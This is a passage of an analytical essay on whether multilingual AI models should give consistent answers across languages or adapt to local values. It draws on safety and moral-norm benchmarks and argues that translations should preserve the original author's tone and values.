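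Levy Yeyati and colleagues make a political argument for consistency. A company serves English, Spanish and French speakers through one product, but each group normally sees only the answers in its own language. Users who don't know that the answers differ can't complain about it or switch to a competitor because of it. Most audits are in English, so a company also has less reason to fix problems in other languages. This is a strong argument for measuring and publishing the differences, but it doesn't require every answer to be the same, since a company could also explain openly why its answers differ.

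Another argument for consistency is that some harms are serious everywhere. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) focuses on what it calls "fundamental safety", such as refusing to help people make weapons or harm themselves. It favors strict translations over native texts for studying how a model handles these cases, because translations keep the meaning constant and change only the language. Everyday morality also overlaps a good deal. French annotators accepted 98% of the norms they checked in HistoiresMorales, although all the norms came from an English collection. But only four people checked them, and the researchers note that the collection leaves out some subjects on which France and the United States strongly disagree, such as carrying weapons.

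One argument for aligning models to local values is that a standard described as universal may reflect the concerns of the country where its authors live. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated safety tests take their categories of harm from an English source. It instead defines 25 kinds of harm for each country, based on local institutions, online platforms and laws.

Smirnov suggests that the Russian and Ukrainian analyses may have been "appropriate localization", in which the model used the political vocabulary that each group of readers would expect. This defence is weak because many Ukrainians speak Russian, and they would get an account of their own country's civil society in terms common in Russian state media. Spanish and Arabic are each spoken in many countries with very different politics. A user's language is therefore a poor guide to their values, and a model that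 adapts to local norms needs better information, such as the user's country or stated preferences.

People in the same community also disagree about matters such as divorce and religion. If a model learns the majority's view as "the local value", it will misrepresent the minority. It could avoid this by describing the disagreement, though that doesn't help when it has to decide whether to carry out a request.

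People who want models to reflect local values can't treat the current differences between languages as a success, because Farid and colleagues found few consistent links between models' decisions and the values they measured among speakers of the same language. For example, how much people cared about preventing harm did not predict the models' decisions in any of the six languages. Models may be more accurate about local customs than about local values. Guo and colleagues found that models answered questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture better in the local language than in English.

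The choice between common and local values matters much less for translation, because a translation should preserve the values of the person who wrote the text. When Leteno and colleagues adapted their stories for French readers, a one-dollar tip became a one-euro tip. That is sensible in a test of French morals, but it would be an error in the translation of a witness's statement. A developer may want a model to write politely about officials in one country, but the model should still translate an angry letter to an official as an angry letter. Developers who adapt a model's own answers to local norms should therefore check whether its translations have also shifted, by having it translate the same texts before and after the change.
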